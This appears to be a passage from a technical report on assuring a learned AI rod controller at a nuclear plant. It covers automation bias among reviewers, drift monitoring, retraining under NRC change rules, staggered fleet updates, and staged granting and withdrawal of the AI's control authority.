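Evidence from other fields suggests that people often fail to catch errors in automated output. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking independent information. In one large experiment, accurate AI improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased AI reduced it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI's output came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and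 the improvement was not statistically significant. In other medical studies, clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of consultations with an automated aid.

Nuclear reviewers have months instead of minutes, several layers of review and a duty to write down their reasons. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, accepts that these conditions help. But he warns that a slow process allows other problems to develop, as reviewers get used to an AI that is usually right, lose practice and assume that a colleague has checked its work. Direct evidence from nuclear licensing is scarce, so his argument is a forecast based on other professions. He supports using AI if organisations adopt five controls:

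- A qualified reviewer forms an initial judgement on important findings before seeing the AI's answer.
- The AI's output displays its uncertainty, assumptions and limits prominently.
- Every finding links to the requirement and source documents behind it.
- Staff regularly do some reviews without AI to maintain their skills.
- A named person is responsible for each judgement, and managers track how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

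Source links alone are not enough, because a conclusion can be wrong even when its link is correct, and an omitted hazard has no link. The best protection against omissions is for reviewers to form their own judgement before reading the AI's draft. For example, before accepting the safety case for the power controller, a reviewer could spend a day listing ways the AI, guard and protection system might fail together, then compare the list with the draft.

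Stein also proposes blind tests in which managers deliberately insert errors into documents. The results can give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. Suppose managers insert 20 errors into a draft, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 9 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as the inserted ones, the reviewers have found about three-quarters of them, so the draft contained about 12 and roughly 3 remain. Genuine errors are probably harder to find, because nobody designed them, so the true number may be higher. The managers must also remove every inserted error before anyone uses the document.

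The regulator may also use AI, and the NRC states that it is doing so to strengthen its review of complex licence applications. If the applicant's drafting tool and the regulator's checking tool rely on similar language models, both may miss the same hazard, which would be a common-cause failure in the review. Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. For the most important claims, at least one reviewer on each side should work from the original evidence without AI.

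## Monitoring and updating the AI in service

The evidence in a safety case describes the plant at the time engineers collected that evidence. The plant then changes, so the evidence can stop supporting the approval of the AI power controller even if the model is unchanged.

### How approval can lapse

For example, plutonium builds up in uranium fuel as it burns, and plutonium releases a smaller share of delayed neutrons than uranium does when it splits. Suppose the delayed-neutron fraction falls from 0.70 to 0.55 per cent over the life of the fuel (illustrative values). A rod step worth 0.01 of that fraction in new fuel is then worth about 0.0127 in old fuel, even if its absolute effect is the same. At 90 per cent power, the guard's ten-second limit is 0.049. Four steps add 0.04 in new fuel and 0.051 in old fuel, so a guard that still uses the commissioning value would allow four steps in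 old fuel, which its designers meant it to block.

Other changes are harder to predict. Sensors drift. A worn pump moves less water, so the coolant leaves the core hotter at the same power. If operators start taking manual control before windy nights, the AI runs only on calmer nights, and its good record no longer shows how it would handle windy ones.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two kinds of drift. In *data drift*, the training data no longer represent what the system encounters, for example when new solar farms lead the grid operator to request reductions at midday instead of at night. In *model drift*, the model no longer represents the process, as with the stronger rod steps. Adelard adds that a learned model usually performs best on the conditions most common in its training data. The approved operating range should therefore include how often each condition occurs, as well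 as the upper and lower limits.

No power reactor is known to use a learned controller, so there are no plant records of how quickly such a controller drifts. The nearest nuclear evidence is from the research reactor PUR-1, where small differences in room temperature caused errors in some of the attack detectors.

### What to monitor and when to act

Four measurements cover most of these changes at the example plant:

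| Measurement | What a rise may mean | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the simulator's predictions and plant readings | Ageing fuel, a drifting sensor or a worn pump | Check the sensors against the heat balance and electricity meter | Limit the AI to the power range where predictions still hold |
| Share of out-of-distribution inputs | New grid requests or a failed sensor | Backup controller takes the rod each time | Keep the AI out of those conditions until engineers have tested it there |
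| Guard interventions | Worse proposals from the AI, or wrong guard settings | Replay the events in the simulator | Return the rod to conventional control |
| Operator overrides | Poor control, or a change in the crew's habits | Ask the crew for their reasons | Retrain the crew or restrict the AI |

Some thresholds come directly from the safety case. If the safety case assumes that the simulator predicts power to within 2 percentage points, even one confirmed larger error invalidates that assumption.

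Other thresholds have to separate a real change from chance. Suppose the guard intervened in an average of four episodes a week during the first months of operation. (Engineers should count blocks within the same hour as one episode, because a single bad night can produce dozens of blocks.) If episodes occur independently, a threshold of ten a week gives a false alarm about once every 2.4 years. The alarm comes after an average of 3.5 weeks if the true rate doubles to eight, and 12 weeks if it rises only to six.

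A fall in overrides can also be a warning. If operators used to override the AI five times a month and now never do, the AI may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it. Adelard warns that users can keep trusting a system because of its past performance after drift has made it less reliable. A guard that never intervenes may be broken, so technicians should regularly send it a test proposal that it is supposed to block, with the rod drive disconnected.

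Engineers should also keep the original baseline for the out-of-distribution detector. If they retrain the detector every month on the latest readings, a slow drift will never look unusual, because each month resembles the one before. They also should not rely on the AI's confidence score, because Adelard finds little evidence that such scores match the probability of a correct output.

### Frozen, scheduled or continuous learning

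A frozen model is the easiest to assure because the version in service is the one engineers tested, but plant conditions drift away from those in its training data. The developer can delay this by training on a wide range of fuel ages and sensor errors, although Adelard notes that broader training data may reduce accuracy in the most common conditions.

Scheduled retraining updates the model with recent data. The three regulators expect AI to need more frequent maintenance than conventional software, but they warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its latest data. For example, if the past year had no sudden turbine trips, a model retrained mainly on that year may handle them worse than the previous version did.

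Continuous learning lets a model adapt fastest, but a reactor controller that keeps learning can also adapt to a fault. If a power sensor slowly drifts low, the controller may come to treat the false reading as normal. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how such a model will change, and would limit continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the model might do.

The example plant's rod controller nearly fits that description, because the guard limits every step. But the guard doesn't catch slow errors, and a model that changed every night would never behave the same way long enough for anyone to find them. It is better to let a copy of the model learn from plant data without controlling anything. Engineers can then freeze the copy, test it and install it during a refuelling shutdown, when they have to measure the new core anyway.

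### How existing rules treat a new version

US reactor owners can make many changes without asking the NRC first. For plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52, 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out which changes need approval. It defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls it, or the evaluation showing that it works. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report covers. For other changes, the owner must keep a written justification and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

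The rule does not mention AI or software versions. The result for a retrained model depends largely on what the safety analysis report claims about the old one:

| What the report relies on | Likely treatment of a retrained model |
|---|---|
| The guard's limits, with nothing assumed about the AI's choices | Probably no amendment, because the worst case is the same |
| A low rate of AI-caused demands | The owner must show no more than a minimal increase, but the rule gives no number or test method |
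| A safety calculation made by the AI | Amendment, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use |

One criterion is ambiguous for a neural network. It requires the owner to get an amendment if a change could make equipment important to safety malfunction "with a different result" from any already evaluated. Adelard expects every retraining to introduce some new errors, so a strict reading could require an amendment for every new version of an AI that is important to safety. If "result" means the effect on the plant, however, a guarded controller with three possible actions cannot produce a new one. The second reading seems more sensible, but the owner should agree on it with the NRC before the first update.

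Fuel burn-up and sensor drift also fall outside the definition of a change in 50.59. They are not modifications, additions or removals, so they do not by themselves trigger an evaluation. The owner therefore has to write the monitoring thresholds into the plant's own procedures or licence conditions.

Part 53 relies more on calculated risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports* requires an amendment if, among other things, a change makes an accident sequence newly significant to risk or reduces defence in depth more than minimally. If a retrained model raises total demands at the example plant from two to three a year, unprotected events rise from 0.0002 to 0.0003 a year. That 50 per cent increase is hard to call minimal under 50.59, but Part 53 might allow it if the plant's total risk stays within its limits.

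The NRC has proposed moving 50.59 in the same direction, with comments due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. That would help with pumps, which have failure records, but for a new model version the owner would be calculating with a failure rate that nobody has measured. The bound from the switch-off rule (at most about 2.5 demands a year) avoids this problem because it is the same for every version.

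An owner could also seek approval for a retraining plan instead of for each retrained model. Part 53 lets owners change what their approved programmes describe without seeking approval again, if the change follows the programme's own requirements and needs no exemption or new technical specification, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*. The regulation doesn't mention retraining, so this use is untested. US medical-device law offers a precedent: a manufacturer can get approval for a plan of future software changes and then make those changes without a new application.

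### An update at the example plant

After a year of operation, engineers retrain the power controller on plant data. The new network has the same inputs, outputs and size. Adelard advises that any change to the data, the model or the training process will probably require complete revalidation of the model, since even the order of the training examples can affect the result. The rest of the safety case fares better:

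| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs, adversarial searches and proofs about the network's outputs | Invalid for the new version |
| Shadow-mode record and the AI's operating history | Invalid for the new version |
| Handover trial and hazard analysis | Review, and repeat where the AI behaves differently |
| Tests of the AI's computer | Repeat the replay and timing tests |
| Calculated worst sequence of rod movements | Stands, because it allows for any sequence of actions |
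| Tests of the guard, backup controller and protection system | Stand, if their software and settings are unchanged |
| Measurements of the rod's effect | Stand until the fuel ages, whatever the model |

Suppose the developer supports its claim of fewer than one limit breach in 1,000 two-day runs with 4,603 failure-free runs, each counted as one demand. Doing that many runs in a fast simulator takes about 26 hours, so testing two new versions a year is no great burden. But the developer must draw new random runs each time, because the old ones no longer provide independent evidence if engineers adjust the model until it passes them.

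Testing several candidate models also weakens the claim. A model that falls just short of the claim has a 1 per cent chance of passing all 4,603 runs. If engineers train ten such models and install whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10 per cent.

Evidence from the real plant takes much longer to replace. Completing 4,603 two-day periods takes about 25 years. If a new version is installed every six months, each version runs for only about 91 periods. If all 91 pass, the owner can claim with 99 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 period in 20 contains a breach. Twelve plants running the same version could support a claim of about 1 in 240, still well short of 1 in 1,000.

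Testing real equipment has a similar limit. The 46,050 rig tests needed to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 take 320 days, so a model replaced every six months would be out of service before its tests finished.

This is a strong reason to base the main safety claim on the guard. If its program stays the same for ten years, engineers can test it once, even if the AI changes twenty times in that period. They will still have to update the guard's value for the rod's effect as the fuel ages, but after changing that one number they can quickly retest the guard at every limit. The guard cannot support the whole claim, because preventing slow errors within its limits still depends on the model. A worse model also makes more errors that the guard must catch, which raises the expected number of misses in proportion.

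### One model across a fleet

Operators of identical plants can learn from each other. A sensor fault that occurs every ten years at one plant will occur about every ten months somewhere in a fleet of twelve. But one bad update can affect all twelve plants, and the three regulators note the potential for common-cause failure when several reactors use the same AI system.

There is no nuclear evidence on releasing AI updates across a fleet, so the best lessons come from ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many machines by hand. It later committed to releasing such files in stages.

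**Staggered release** limits how many plants a bad update can reach. Suppose an owner has twelve plants, and a new version has a fault that appears on average once in 200 days of operation at one plant. If the owner installs the update at all twelve at once, the fault appears after about 17 days, with every plant exposed. If the owner runs it at one plant for 30 days and then at four plants for 60 days, there is a 74 per cent chance of finding the fault before the other eight receive it. The trial needs to include plants with new fuel and plants with old fuel. A trial run in summer would also miss a fault that appears only in winter.

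Rollback limits how long a faulty update can do harm once someone has found the fault. The plant should first switch to its backup controller, because the previous AI version may no longer suit the current state of the fuel. Engineers can reinstall that version after checking it against current conditions. Rollback does not reverse rod drive wear or uneven fuel burn-up that has already occurred. It is also a change in its own right, so the owner should write the justification for it before installing the update.

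**Deliberate diversity** means running different models at different plants. With two models, a bad update might trip six plants and take 600 megawatts off the grid instead of 1,200. But the owner has to test both models, and operating experience with each builds up half as fast. Two models trained in the same simulator may also share its errors.

For this fleet, staggered release with a conventional backup at every plant is the best choice. The money for a second AI would be better spent on an independently written simulator, which could test every version. The owner should also compare plants before pooling their records. According to Nuclear News, the NRC's July proposal would drop "increased standardization" as a criterion for changes to certified designs, so plants that start out identical may not stay identical.

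### Widening and withdrawing the AI's authority

The phased deployment that Adelard recommends comes without numerical criteria for moving on, so those below are illustrative.

| Stage | Conditions for entry | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The AI has passed its simulator and hardware tests | It has met every condition planned for its first period of control, and the guard would have blocked no more proposals than predicted |
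| Advice | Crews reject deliberately wrong plans in a training simulator | For six months, accepted plans follow the grid better than the backup controller would, with no more rod movement |
| Limited control, 80–100% power | The crew has passed the handover trial, and the backup controls the rod for a few hours each week | Over one load of fuel, heat distribution matches predictions and engineers explain every guard intervention |
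| Limited control, 50–100% power | The AI has passed shadow mode over the wider range, and the owner has any approval needed | No further stage, but a review at each refuelling |

In the advice stage, the AI should offer a plan for the next hour instead of a suggestion every ten seconds. A retrained model should go back to shadow mode, but it can move through the stages faster than the first version did if the guard and the operating range are unchanged.

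Taking control authority away from the AI should be easier than granting it. The plant should automatically transfer control of the rod to the backup controller if the guard's self-test fails, if the AI's and the guard's power readings disagree, or if the model file does not match the approved version. Any operator should be able to make the same transfer without giving a reason first. Managers should withdraw the AI if it causes two demands in a year, if prediction errors exceed those in the safety case, or if too few operators have recently practiced operating without it.

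The three regulators advise developers to consider when and how control can return to the AI after a person has intervened. After a brief handover, half an hour of steady operation may be enough. If the AI was withdrawn from service, engineers should first find the cause and test the remedy. A month without a recurrence is poor evidence that the problem has gone, since a rare fault can easily go that long without appearing.

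The minimum crew should also be large enough to run the plant on the backup controller for as long as an investigation of the AI takes. If the owner has cut the crew to a size that can cope only while the AI is working, managers will be under pressure to keep the AI running despite every warning.
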